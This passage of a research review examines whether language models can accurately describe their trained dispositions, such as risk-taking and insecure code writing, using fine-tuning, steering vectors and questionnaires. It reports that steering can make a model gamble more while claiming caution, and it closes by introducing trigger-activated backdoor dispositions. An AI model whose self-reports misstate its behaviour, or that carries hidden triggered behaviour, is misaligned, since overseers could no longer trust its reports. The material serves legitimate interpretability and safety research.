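| Native preferences, before training on accurate reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
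| Native preferences, after training on accurate reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) describe the first experiment, with its check against common-sense guessing, as the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind. They add that the models may have been recalling a stored fact about their preferences, but this would not make the reports less accurate.

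The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80. The models came close to that after training on accurate reports, but were well below it after training on choices alone. Atkinson and colleagues found that Qwen3's reports became accurate only long after its choices did.

However, a correlation does not separate how accurately a model reports the sizes of its weights from how accurately it reports their signs. Suppose a model reports every weight as either +100 or −100, so that its reports give only the sign. If the true weights are spread evenly between −100 and +100 and the model gets every sign right, its reports will correlate with them at 0.87. If it gets four signs in five right, with its mistakes falling at random, the correlation will be 0.52, about the same as GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini achieved before the extra training.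 The real models gave graded numbers, which may well contain information about size, but the correlations alone can't show how much. Correlations also don't measure overall scale, so a model that reported every weight at half its true size would still score 1.

The result for native preferences shows that training on reports also improves reports of preferences that the experimenters did not train into the model. But it does less to rule out guessing. Common sense about what people like could shape both the model's choices and its reports, which would explain why they already correlated at 0.46 and 0.40 before the extra training. Atkinson and colleagues suggest the same explanation for Qwen3 models that reported their preferences better than chance before any fine-tuning. Common sense less easily explains the rise to about 0.7, unless the training taught the models to apply it more consistently.

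*Strangers to Themselves* reports a narrower benefit from this kind of training. Four models trained on records of their own measured behavior got better at predicting it, but only for the types of question and the level of detail in the training data. This is consistent with the results of Plunkett and colleagues, whose native-preference test used new products and characters but kept the same format of two options, five attributes and a scale from −100 to 100. The benefit of their training carried over to new content, but they did not test whether it would carry over to a different kind of disposition, such as risk or patience.

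The training in *Strangers to Themselves* also changed the behavior the models were learning to predict, so a model can end up with an accurate description of how it behaved before the training.

### Is a report about Macbeth a report about the model?

The models in Plunkett and colleagues' experiments were instructed to make hypothetical decisions not for themselves but "on behalf of different people or characters", and each question began by telling the model to imagine being one of them. If a model told to imagine being Macbeth reports a dislike of high ceilings, it might simply have learned a fact about Macbeth, much as other models learned that "City 12345" was Paris.

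One reason to call the answer a self-report is that Macbeth's taste in condos exists only in the training choices and in what the model learned from them. Another is that the researchers asked about the model's own decision, specifically how heavily "you believe you weighted" each attribute. They also judged the answer against the weights behind the model's actual choices, not the ones they had assigned to Macbeth, so if the model had learned the wrong weights, an accurate report would have described those wrong weights.

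But these weights apply only when the model plays one character buying one type of product, which is too narrow to count as a disposition. The same model has 99 other sets of weights for other characters. Its reports therefore describe how it makes decisions in a given role and reveal little about what it prefers outside that role. In the risk experiments, by contrast, the questions are about the model itself, but the answers show little more than whether it leans toward or away from risk.

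The distinction matters in practice because some models choose differently depending on who benefits. Mikaelson and colleagues repeated their token gamble with the model choosing for itself, for a human or for another AI. Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent was 9.10 tokens for itself, 7.98 for a human and 9.48 for another AI. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had a certainty equivalent of 9.60 for itself and 7.76 for a human. Four of the nine models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, did not distinguish meaningfully between recipients. A user who asks Kimi K3 how cautious it is needs to know whether the answer is about its own tokens or the user's.

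### Scope

The statement "I am risk-seeking" is unqualified, so it covers money, health and friendships, at both small and large stakes. Training on one kind of gamble can make it true in some of these areas and false in others. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* tested how far a learned attitude extends by following its lottery training with a standard questionnaire for people, which has 30 questions on ethical, financial, recreational, social, and health and safety risks. The card and balloon games that Kocielnik and colleagues gave to models also test risk-taking beyond simple lotteries.

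Risk aversion can depend on the size of the stakes, even in models that nobody has trained on gambles. Mikaelson and colleagues gave models gambles with expected values from $10 to $10 million, each with an even chance of paying half or one and a half times that value. Claude Sonnet 5 would accept a sure amount about 10% below the expected value at $10 and about 24% below it at $10 million, which means it would give up an even chance of $5 million or $15 million for a sure $7.6 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10 but accepted about 8% less than the expected value at $10 million, so describing itself as "risk-neutral" would be accurate at low stakes but slightly wrong at high ones.

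The details of a situation can matter as much as the amounts. In some of Mikaelson and colleagues' more realistic scenarios, a bad outcome had a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing or the authorities seizing a bank. Models that were cautious in these scenarios stayed cautious when the researchers reworded the prompt. Their caution was much less stable where a bad outcome only meant a lower number, such as less revenue. In some of those scenarios, most of the change came from adding that the goal was to maximize that number. Such a model would describe itself more accurately as "cautious when a bad result would trigger something serious" than as "cautious".

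*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether a trained attitude to risk extends beyond its training. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to be risk-averse in low-stakes gambles, then tested it with stakes up to 98 orders of magnitude higher. Before training, the model chose the safe option in about 2% of the highest-stakes situations. Fine-tuning on risk-averse answers raised this to about 70%, training on pairs of better and worse answers to 52%, and a steering vector to 39%. They found similar effects in two other sizes of Qwen3, and in Gemma and Llama models.

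After the most effective training, "risk-averse" would correctly describe the model's usual choice even at enormous stakes, but the model would still take the gamble about three times in ten. After steering, it would gamble more than half the time at those stakes, so the description would fit its small choices but not its largest ones. Zhang and colleagues measured choices rather than self-descriptions, so their results don't show whether a model trained this way would mention that limit.

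## One change inside the model that alters both choices and self-descriptions

A single change inside the model may cause both the risky choices and the self-description. Many concepts correspond to directions in a model's activations. Pushing the activations along a direction strengthens the concept, and pushing them the other way weakens it. Suppose a model already has a direction for boldness before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could easily make risky answers more probable by pushing the activations along that direction, and the same push could change the answer to "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" without the model having to examine its own choices.

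Wang and colleagues propose this shared-cause explanation, which they call a "fuzzy hypothesis". They suggest that the original model already represents the concept and uses that representation in many tasks, so training that strengthens it for one task also changes the model's behavior on the others. Their evidence comes from the risky and safe copies of Gemma 3 12B.

### The same vector for every text

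Each layer of Gemma has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the activations at each word separately. Wang and colleagues attached adapters only to the MLPs. On questions about the model itself, a single adapter on any layer from about 20 to 30 worked as well as adapters on all 48 layers, and the best results came from around layer 22.

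A single adapter is easy to study, because subtracting the layer's normal output from its output with the adapter shows exactly what the adapter adds. These adapters had rank 64, so they could have added very different vectors to different words. To find out whether they did, the researchers ran the model on one of the training questions and on a passage about Admiral Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleet before Trafalgar. They recorded what the adapter added at the last 20 words or word fragments of each text, which gave 40 vectors, and compared every pair by cosine similarity:

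cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. Its absolute value was close to 1 for almost all of the 780 pairs, so the adapter was pushing along the same line whether the text was about a gamble or a naval campaign.

An absolute value can't show whether the adapter sometimes pushed backward along that line. The *Interim Research Report* gives clearer evidence from an earlier test on about 90 word fragments from a Wikipedia passage on poetry. Apart from the first, the vectors added in the safe model all had similarities close to 1 with each other, so they pointed in nearly the same direction.

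The training data may explain why the adapter doesn't distinguish between texts. Every question rewards the same kind of choice, so training doesn't penalize an adapter that pushes toward caution at every word. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a similar effect in 33 models with other kinds of narrow training. The researchers compared each fine-tuned model's activations with those of its original on the first few words of random web text. In a model trained on risky financial advice, the average difference pointed toward words such as "stocks" and "investments", and adding more of that difference made the model promote high-growth stocks in reply to an unrelated writing request.

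The researchers suspect that this constant bias is a form of overfitting to uniform data, and mixing unrelated text into the training mostly removed it. A model that learned to gamble as a small part of broader training might not add the same vector everywhere, so the Gemma results may not explain how such a model comes to describe itself.

### Replacing the adapter with a vector

If the adapter only adds a vector, the vector should work without the adapter. Wang and colleagues extracted a vector in two ways. They rescaled 20 of the adapter's vectors to length 1 and averaged them, and they separately took the first principal component, which is the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. They set each extracted vector's length to match how far the adapter pushed along that direction on average.

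They also trained a vector, starting from a random one of length 1 and keeping the model's weights frozen. They applied this vector only at the last position before the model's answer. It was more accurate than the layer 22 adapter on held-out choices and did at least as well on questions about the model itself.

Bozoukov and colleagues repeated both approaches and extended them to insecure code and the secret-word game. Their adapter for risk was as small as possible, with rank 1 and on layer 19 alone of Gemma 2 9B. The table gives the share of answers that correctly described the trained behavior:

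| What the researchers added | Risk | Insecure code | Secret word "ring" | Secret word "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapter on one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| First principal component | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Vector trained from scratch | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

A rank-1 adapter can only add multiples of one vector, so it is not very surprising that a single vector can replace it. The similarity between the vectors from Wang and colleagues' rank-64 adapter is stronger evidence, because that adapter could have learned a more complicated change.

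### Words close to the "safety" vector

In its last step, a language model compares its final activations with a stored vector for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, and the best matches get the highest logits. Researchers can apply the same step directly to a steering vector to see which words it favors, a method called the logit lens.

In the *Interim Research Report*, the vocabulary entries closest to the averaged vector from the safe copy of Gemma 3 include "cautious", "limiting" and "reduction", along with Chinese, Japanese and Kannada words for reducing or having less. The farthest include "thrilling" and "exhilarating". The similarities are small, at most 0.10 in either direction, and Gemma's vocabulary is so large that some entries might score nearly as high against a random vector. The list is convincing because so many of the words are related in meaning. The same method,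 the logit lens, produced only unrelated fragments for a vector that made the model identify an unnamed city as Tokyo.

The list also suggests that the vector might change the self-description simply by making nearby words, such as "cautious", more probable as answers. This can't explain the choices, because the model answered those questions with only the letter A or B. It is also unlikely to fully explain the self-descriptions. The vector trained from scratch works just as well, even though fewer of its closest words relate to caution. In Bozoukov and colleagues' tests, the vectors also led to correct numerical ratings, which contain no words for risk or safety.

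### Did the direction exist before training?

The vector trained from scratch has a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the averaged one. The Gemma 3 team suggests that many different directions may steer the model toward safety equally well. Similarly, Wang and colleagues trained vectors for a task about mathematical functions and found that repeating the training from a different random start gave a vector with little similarity to the previous one. So even if the original model represents caution, training doesn't seem to produce one particular direction for it.

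Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, provide more direct evidence that a model has a usable direction without fine-tuning. They had an ordinary copy of Gemma 2 9B, the model that Bozoukov and colleagues trained, choose between pairs of gambles that paid $0, $50 or $100. After each choice, they kept the chosen gamble and replaced the other. Gambles that Gemma preferred came up more often over 3,000 choices, so their frequency gave an estimate of how strongly it preferred each kind. They then fitted a linear model that predicted this preference from Gemma's activations, and used its coefficients as a steering vector.

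Adding the vector made Gemma choose risky options more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The vector also changed how risky the model rated 150 activities, such as bungee jumping, and how it completed sentences about them. The model wrote that stealing an extra cable TV connection "is not ethical" when the vector was subtracted, but called it "a slightly more minor offense compared to some other types of theft" when the vector was added.

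Some other results fit less well with a single direction for boldness. A vector made from the difference between words such as "danger" and words such as "shelter" barely changed the model's choices, so the direction that separates words about risk from words about safety may not be the one that affects gambling. The vector derived from choices had its largest effect on gambles at layer 39 and on ratings at layer 8. The ratings were also about activities in general, so they don't show whether the vector would change the model's description of itself.

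### Separate directions for risk and insecure code

Bozoukov and colleagues investigated whether one vector makes a model better at describing any behavior or only changes what it says about risk. They trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on risky choices and on insecure code, then compared three vectors from each copy. The cosine similarities ranged from −0.27 to 0.19, with most close to zero.

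The low similarity between the risk and code vectors is by itself weak evidence that the two behaviors have separate representations, because Wang and colleagues found that even two vectors trained for the same function can have little similarity. Bozoukov and colleagues also removed from each risk vector the part that points along a code vector, and the share of correct answers about risk stayed between 0.92 and 1.00. That result adds little, because removing this part barely changes a risk vector that is nearly at right angles to the code vector. Even at a similarity of −0.27, the risk vector would keep √(1 − 0.27²), or about 96%, of its length.

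A better test applies the vectors from one behavior to questions about the other. With a risk vector, 18–22% of the answers about code counted as self-aware, meaning they described the code as insecure. With a code vector, 10–11% of the answers about risk described the model as risk-seeking. Without scores for the unsteered model, it's hard to tell a small effect from none, but the vectors don't transfer well.

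Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that self-awareness is specific to each domain, and that models may be adopting "self-aware personas" suited to the context instead of developing a unified awareness. The transfer test supports only the narrower conclusion that the vectors carry information about a particular behavior. There is no obvious reason a risk vector would make a model write insecure code. If the model still writes secure code, "secure" is the accurate answer, and a model with a general ability to describe itself would also give it. The scoring would count that answer as a failure of self-awareness.

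### Looking for a separate self-report process

Even if one vector changes both choices and self-descriptions, the model might use a separate process to describe itself. The Gemma 3 team looked for signs of such a process by comparing the layers at which the vector affected the answers to different kinds of questions. They used four sets of ten: the questions about the model, the same questions reworded to leave out "you", choices in an unfamiliar format, and held-out choices like those in training. For each question, they added the averaged safety vector at each layer in turn, with a range of positive and negative strengths, and recorded how the logits of the risky and safe answers changed.

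If the model worked out its self-description in much later layers than its choices, adding a vector at a late layer should change the description but not the choices. The vector affected all four sets at roughly the same layers. The effect may have come slightly later for the questions about the model, but the same was true of the reworded questions and the choices in the unfamiliar format. The team therefore suggested that there may be no separate "awareness mechanism". As further support, they noted that removing "you" had only a small effect, though it should have made the model less likely to use such a mechanism.

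Josh Levy objected in a comment that the results could have another explanation. Fine-tuning might change both the model's tendency and, to a lesser extent, its awareness of that tendency, and one vector could produce both changes. Adding that vector would then shift both kinds of answer in the same direction, as the team observed. Levy also doubted that removing "you" from a question eliminates the need for self-knowledge, since "which is better, safety or risk?" is hardly different from "which do you prefer, safety or risk?"

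The report's author agreed that the evidence was inconclusive. Levy had noted that the vector affected self-descriptions less than choices, but the author answered that effect sizes can't be compared across such different sets of questions. The comparison also has a more basic limit, because two processes can run in the same layers. A question about someone else, such as whether a typical accountant prefers risk or safety, might be a better control than one without "you". If the vector changed that answer just as much, the model's self-description would look like part of a general shift in how it talks about risk.

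Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, used a more precise method on a different task. They trained Qwen3-8B to explain how its answer to a multiple-choice question would change without a hint in the prompt, while keeping its ordinary answers close to those of the original model. They then took two questions with the same hint but different answers and copied activations from one to the other, at one layer and one position in the text at a time. For each copy they calculated

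(ℓ_patched − ℓ_target) / (ℓ_source − ℓ_target)

where each ℓ is a logit. The result is 0 if the copied activations have no effect and 1 if they fully reproduce the output for the source question. The researchers did this once for the model's answer and once for its explanation. Across layers and positions, the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.89, so the activations that mattered for the answer were largely the ones that mattered for the explanation.

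The correlation was 0.527 in a comparison model whose explanations matched the original model's behavior better than they matched its own. Some correlation is expected in any model, because both tasks require it to read the same question. The difference between 0.527 and 0.89 is better evidence of a shared cause than the layer comparison in Gemma. But Guo and colleagues' models had been trained to explain themselves, so the result may not hold for a model trained only on risky choices.

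### By-product or existing link

There are two common readings of the steering experiments. One is that training targeted only the model's choices, and the change happened to spread to its answers about itself. The other is that the model already linked behavior with self-description. A commenter on the *Interim Research Report* took the second view, calling self-awareness "structurally latent" because the model's representations of behavior and self-description already seem to be aligned.

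The readings are compatible. If v is a small vector added at one layer, its effect on the risky answer's lead over the safe one is approximately

change in lead ≈ g · v

where g describes how sensitive the answer to a particular question is to changes at that layer. Training on risky choices looks for a v that makes g · v large for questions about gambles. Questions about the model have their own g, which the training ignores. The self-description changes in the right direction only if g · v is positive for those questions as well. It is a by-product because the training never aimed at it, but it depends on how the network already responds to v.

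The vectors trained from scratch show that, in Gemma, the link between gambling and self-description existed before the training on choices. All of the model's weights stayed frozen, so the training could only find a vector that affected both through existing connections. This is less certain with an ordinary adapter, which changes the weights and might create a new connection.

The link could still be very general. A vector that makes the model bolder about everything would change its judgments of other people's risks along with its description of itself, as Zhu and colleagues' example of the stolen cable connection suggests. Not every vector that changes choices has such broad effects. In four other untrained models, Kocielnik and colleagues found that the directions that changed risky choices were nearly at right angles to those that changed self-descriptions. They suggest that fine-tuning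 on risky choices may strengthen an initially weak connection. For a vector trained with frozen weights, the explanation would instead have to be that training found, among the many directions that make a model gamble, one that also affects what the model says about itself.

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) argues that there is no intrinsic reason to expect a learned behavior's direction to influence self-reports. Extensive training teaches chat models to describe themselves as helpful and harmless, and this habit may override the effect of any single direction. To counteract it, Kutsyk and Zieliński train an adapter that keeps the behavior's direction active while the model answers general questions about itself. When they use a random direction instead, the model does not report the behavior.

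The Gemma 3 tests gave this habit little chance to interfere, because they left out the chat format.

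## When reported and actual preferences come apart

The Gemma experiments used choices similar to the training examples and a few direct questions about risk. In broader tests, a model's choices often change while its self-reports stay the same, or the reverse. Atkinson and colleagues use the term faithfulness for the agreement between the preferences a model reports and those its choices reveal, and this agreement can be very low even in a model that has learned to choose well.

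### Measuring risk-taking with games and questionnaires

Kocielnik and colleagues steered four chat models that they had not fine-tuned on choices: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B. They measured the models' behavior with two games that psychologists use to study risk-taking in people.

In the Columbia Card Task, the player faces 32 face-down cards and knows how many of them are loss cards. Turning over a loss card brings a large penalty and ends the round, while each of the remaining cards adds points. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, the player earns a little money with each pump of a balloon, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point and the player loses the money. The models had to say in advance how many cards they would turn over or how many times they would pump.

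The researchers did not collect single answers. They read the probability that a model gave to each possible number and calculated a score for the card game:

score = log P(more than 16 cards) − log P(16 cards or fewer)

The balloon game score compares the upper and lower halves of the range in the same way, but it is less reliable because the models rarely answered that question with a bare number. The permitted answers had only about 4% of the total probability.

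Kocielnik and colleagues measured self-reports with two questionnaires written for people. The Big Five Inventory (BFI-44) lists 44 descriptions, such as "is talkative", to rate from 1 to 5. None of them is about risk, so the researchers combined the five personality traits to match a pattern found in people who take more risks, who tend to be more extraverted and open, and less neurotic, agreeable and conscientious. In the other questionnaire, DOSPERT, the model rates how likely it would be to do each of 30 risky activities, such as betting a day's income at the horse races. For both questionnaires, the score compares the probability of high ratings with that of low ones.

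### The unit of measurement

The researchers added each steering vector to the model's middle layers, once in the risk-seeking direction and once in the opposite direction. The difference between the two scores is the vector's swing. Some models are much easier to steer than others, so they divided each swing by a measure of how far random vectors moved the same model on the same test:

effect = swing of the vector / standard deviation of the swings of random vectors

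Effects are measured in control standard deviations. An effect counted only if it was in the intended direction and more than 3.5 of these units from the random vectors' average. On the card game, using this unit reduced the gap between the most and least steerable models from a factor of 9.8 to 1.9. On the DOSPERT questionnaire, the gap grew from a factor of 4.2 to 5.7, so averages across models are least reliable there.

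A shift of many control standard deviations does not necessarily mean a dramatic change in behavior. One vector built from the card game had a typical swing of 1.77 on the original scale, which multiplies the odds of turning over more than half the cards by about 6. That is a clear change, but it equals dozens of control standard deviations mainly because random vectors hardly affect the answer.

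### Nine ways of building a vector

The nine methods fall into four groups:

| Source of the vector | Methods | Median effect on choices | Median effect on self-reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own choices in a game | 2 | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 3 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five personality profiles | 2 | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| Instructions for a game | 2 | 6.2 | 6.9 on BFI-44, 33.4 on DOSPERT |

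For one of the own-choice methods, the researchers showed the model 32 versions of the card game that differed in the number of loss cards and the size of gains and losses. They ranked the versions by how many cards the model would turn over on average. They then computed the vector, without using any text about risk-taking, by subtracting the average activations for the bottom 16 versions from those for the top 16.

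The resulting vectors changed choices in every model and both games, but their effect on self-reports was mostly too small to distinguish from that of random vectors. As the researchers raised the steering strength to eight times its usual level, the average effect on choices peaked at 108 units, while the effect on self-reports never exceeded 3.4.

Steering with vectors from descriptions did the opposite, making models describe themselves as bolder without reliably making them gamble more. One set of descriptions contrasted people who put much of their income into a speculative stock with people who keep their savings in safe accounts. Weak steering does not explain the result. When Kocielnik and colleagues gave models the same descriptions as written instructions, the effect was much stronger, but choices still accounted for only about 15% of the combined change in choices and self-reports.

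Only the vectors from game instructions, such as "Take maximum risks", changed both reported and actual preferences. Much of their effect on choices came from the suggestion of a large number. A vector from an instruction to turn over many cards, with no mention of risk, had about 1.5 times the effect of the vector from the instruction to take risks. The researchers removed twelve such surface features from the instruction vectors, including large quantities and the format of a rating scale. This left 32% of their effect on choices, which was indistinguishable from the effect of random vectors.

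### What the own-choice vectors contain

The own-choice vectors kept 74% of their effect in the same test, so they contain more than "choose a large number", but they may not contain a taste for risk. The model turned over more cards in some versions of the game than in others, perhaps partly because those versions had better odds. Turning over eight of the 32 cards is safe 75% of the time with one loss card, but only 41% of the time with three. A player who turns over more cards in the first version is responding to the odds rather than being bolder. The vectors could therefore represent something like "this is a good game to keep playing".

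The vectors' failure to carry over between games supports this reading. Vectors from the card game had little effect on the balloon game, and vice versa. On average, they kept only 7% of their effect in the other game. A change this narrow does not make "I am a risk-taker" accurate, so an unchanged self-report is not a major failure of self-knowledge.

The mismatch is harder to justify for the vectors from descriptions. Steering with them changed how a model described itself in general, but its behavior did not change to match, so the description became less accurate.

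### Pushing choices and self-reports in opposite directions

Kocielnik and colleagues next combined a vector B that mainly changed choices with a vector S that mainly changed self-reports:

v = (1 − β)B + sβS

Here β sets the share of the self-report vector, from 0.3 to 0.7, and s is either +1 or −1. The researchers rescaled the result to a standard length before adding it to the model. With s = +1, both parts push toward risk or both toward caution, and choices and self-reports moved in the same direction in 91% of cases. With s = −1, choices and self-reports moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases, ranging from 69% in OLMo to 89% in Qwen.

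If a single internal direction controlled both choices and self-reports, the two should not be able to separate. The two parts of the combination would partly cancel, and the stronger part would determine both the choice and the report. The researchers simulated that case, and choices and self-reports did not separate at any value of β.

Making a model gamble more while reporting more caution was about as easy as doing the reverse. This would be a problem for anyone who relied on a questionnaire to check whether a model is safe. But the percentages describe the direction of change, so a model that moved toward caution on a questionnaire did not necessarily end up calling itself cautious. The 77% rate also excludes Qwen and OLMo on DOSPERT, because the self-report vectors did not push those two models toward risk there. Including them lowers the rate to about 71%.

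Reported and actual preferences were also not fully separate. In Ministral, one vector derived from the model's card choices moved BFI-44 scores by 6.5 units and DOSPERT scores by 15.0, both in the same direction as its choices. When a choice vector also shifted a model's reports in this way, it was harder to make the reports contradict the choices. Choices and reports are therefore somewhat connected even without fine-tuning, but the connection is weak and varies between models.

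### Learning to choose before learning to report

A model's self-reports can also lag behind its choices during training. Atkinson and colleagues' Qwen3-32B model chose well by checkpoint 1,000, when its reports were still poor. Its reports were accurate by checkpoint 3,000.

The researchers had trained and tested the model without letting it reason in writing before it answered. When they let it reason during the tests, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training, without the early collapse. The result comes from a single training run, but it suggests that the model had information about its preferences early in training and could not use it when answering immediately. When allowed to reason, it might have considered a few imaginary purchases and worked out its preferences from those.

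To find where the model stored the preferences, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from more and more of the 64 layers and noted where performance changed. The change came five or six layers earlier in the checkpoint that reported its preferences well. They suggest that a model can report its preferences only if it stores them early enough to be used by the machinery it already has for putting information into words. Preferences stored later could still determine whether the model answers A or B.

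They tested this idea on Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers and did not report faithfully when they trained all of them. When they trained adapters on only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, the model still chose well and its reports became much more accurate. Training fewer layers was not enough by itself, since faithfulness stayed around zero or below when they trained only later layers.

The 14B model could report its new preferences when training had to store them in its early layers, so model size does not strictly limit this ability.

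The same experiments may partly explain the results for the 4B and 8B models, whose reports tended to be the reverse of their actual preferences. The 14B model showed a similar pattern when its later layers were free to change. Atkinson and colleagues speculate that the smaller models learn only the kind of late representation that leads to inaccurate reports. This would not explain why the reports are reversed, a question the researchers leave open.

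### Comparing the computations behind choices and reports

If a faithful model uses the same stored preferences to choose and to report, the same parts of its adapter should matter for both. To test this, Atkinson and colleagues trained a very small extra adapter on top of each of the 32B model's early and late checkpoints, using the purchases of one new character. They repeated this for many characters and kept 32 pairs in which both models chose well but only the one based on the late checkpoint reported accurately.

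They then gradually turned each small adapter from off to fully on and estimated how much each part of it contributed to the change in the model's output. They did this separately for choices and for reports, and compared the two lists of contributions by cosine similarity. The average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. Contributions to reports peaked at layer 38 in both groups. Contributions to choices also peaked there in the faithful models, but peaked at layer 49 in the unfaithful ones.

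These scores are estimates, so the researchers also switched off all but the parts of the adapter that mattered most for one task, then tested the model on the other. The unfaithful models needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as the faithful ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

This is good evidence that choosing and reporting overlap more in the faithful group. But every faithful model was built on the late checkpoint and every unfaithful one on the early checkpoint, so some other difference between the checkpoints could contribute. A comparison within the early checkpoint avoids this problem, but across its 100 characters the correlation between similarity and faithfulness was only about 0.20 (95% confidence interval from just above zero to 0.38). Scores also varied a lot within each group, so a low score does not show that a particular model's report is wrong.

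### When questionnaires predict behavior

The steering results might seem less surprising if questionnaires are a poor way to learn about a model. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested when questionnaires work, using 11 models and four kinds of behavior: risk-taking in the card game, agreeing with others under social pressure, honesty about confidence, and implicit bias. It compared the Big Five Inventory with questions about a specific intention, such as whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in this game. In people, specific intentions correlate with behavior at about 0.47, while correlations for broad traits rarely exceed 0.20.

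For each model, they varied the temperature (which controls how random its answers are), the random seed and the system prompt, and checked whether the self-reports rose and fell with the behavior. When the questionnaire and the card game were in the same conversation, intentions correlated with behavior at 0.22. In separate conversations, the correlation was 0.12, which would account for only about 1% of the variation in behavior. The difference between the two correlations is within the margin of error. For the card game, honesty and social pressure, the best Big Five traits correlated with behavior at only 0.06 to 0.07, even in the same conversation.

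The social pressure result shows how a shared conversation can create agreement between models' self-reports and their behavior. The correlation between the two was 0.47 in the same conversation and −0.07 in separate ones. The self-reports stayed fairly consistent, but the models behaved differently when they had just answered questions about how they would behave. For honesty, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. Across all the tasks, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations.

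Questionnaires give a misleading picture partly because their wording reveals what they measure. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models' questionnaire answers with the probabilities they gave to different replies to real users' questions. Two questionnaires about values ranked a model's values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74, but the correlation between either questionnaire and the replies was only about 0.3. When the researchers rewrote the items to make the trait less obvious, the models' answers to related items became less consistent. Part of the apparent consistency therefore comes from models recognizing the trait and giving the answer that sounds best.

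Questionnaires designed for language models may not solve the problem. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote items about things chatbots do, such as refusing too often or adding unnecessary disclaimers. The answers were reliable, but their average correlation with people's ratings of the models' behavior was only 0.09. Wordiness was a partial exception, at 0.40.

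A model may also have no single attitude to risk for a questionnaire to measure. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) found that all twelve models tested were risk-averse when choosing investments, but that their estimated preferences changed with the prompt. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a large study that found a similar problem in people. Participants' answers to different risk questionnaires agreed with each other, but their behavior in risk games agreed only weakly with those answers or with their behavior in other games.

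None of these studies trained a consistent preference into a model before asking about it. They give good reason to distrust an ordinary chatbot's account of how cautious it is, but they are weaker evidence about a model that has learned to take the risky option every time.

### Do these results contradict the shared vector?

Wang and colleagues found that one vector can change both choices and self-descriptions in Gemma. None of Kocielnik and colleagues' nine methods reliably produced such a vector, but this doesn't contradict the finding, because a method can fail to find a vector that exists. Such vectors exist in their own work, where each combined vector with s = +1 changes both choices and self-reports, even though its two parts are nearly at right angles.

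This also weakens the case that the Gemma vector represents a single concept of boldness, because a vector that changes both choices and self-descriptions could be the sum of two unrelated parts. That is unlikely for the Gemma vector, though, since nothing in training on choices alone would have favored adding a separate part for self-descriptions.

Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers obtained their vectors. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on varied scenarios, so a vector could succeed only by representing something the scenarios had in common, such as risk. The own-choice vectors came from different versions of a single game, so they could succeed by representing a cue specific to that game.

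But a vector built from a narrow task can still have broader effects. Zhu and colleagues built theirs from Gemma's choices between simple gambles, and it also changed how risky the model rated everyday activities. They recorded the activations while Gemma judged how attractive each gamble was, whereas Kocielnik and colleagues recorded them just before the model gave a number of cards. A judgment of attractiveness may be closer to the information a model uses when it describes or rates something.

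The questions also differed in directness. "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" is directly about the trained tendency, while a questionnaire measures it through many items, some of which have little to do with gambling. A model that has learned to take risky bets could accurately deny that it is talkative, drives without a seat belt or passes off other people's work as its own. A lack of change on BFI-44 is therefore weak evidence of a false self-report. DOSPERT is a fairer test, and the strong effect of the game instructions shows that steering can change DOSPERT results.

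Atkinson and colleagues' results are also consistent with the shared vector explanation, because one fixed vector can't supply different preferences for 100 characters. Their models had to look up the right preferences and use them in both tasks, so choices and reports could more easily differ.

The shared vector is therefore best understood as a result of a particular kind of training on Gemma, not as evidence that language models in general have one internal control for both taking risks and reporting them.

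### An experiment that would decide

The two lines of research differ in their models, vectors, games, questions and use of the chat format, so comparing their published results can't show which difference matters. In a better experiment, researchers would train a vector on Wang and colleagues' scenarios in Gemma and in the four models that Kocielnik and colleagues used, and build own-choice and description vectors in the same models. They would then test every vector on new scenarios, both games, both questionnaires and the direct questions, with and without the chat format.

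The most informative test would be to measure how the scenario-trained vector affects the card game and DOSPERT. If it changed both, the vector would have captured a broad tendency that the model also reports, and the own-choice vectors would have been too narrow. If it changed the direct answers but neither the card game nor DOSPERT, Gemma's apparent self-knowledge would depend on questions that closely match the training. If it changed the direct answers and the card game but not DOSPERT, the disagreement would probably come from the questionnaire.

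A useful reverse check would be to apply the own-choice vectors to the direct questions. If a vector from the card game made a model answer "risk" but left its DOSPERT score unchanged, the two sets of findings would differ at least partly because of how researchers ask, rather than how they build the vector.

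## Dispositions that appear only when a trigger is present

A conditional disposition is a tendency that a model shows only when a trigger is in the prompt. For example, a model might gamble after a certain code word and play safe otherwise. Security researchers call such a hidden disposition a backdoor, because anyone who knows the trigger can switch on behavior that ordinary testing would miss.

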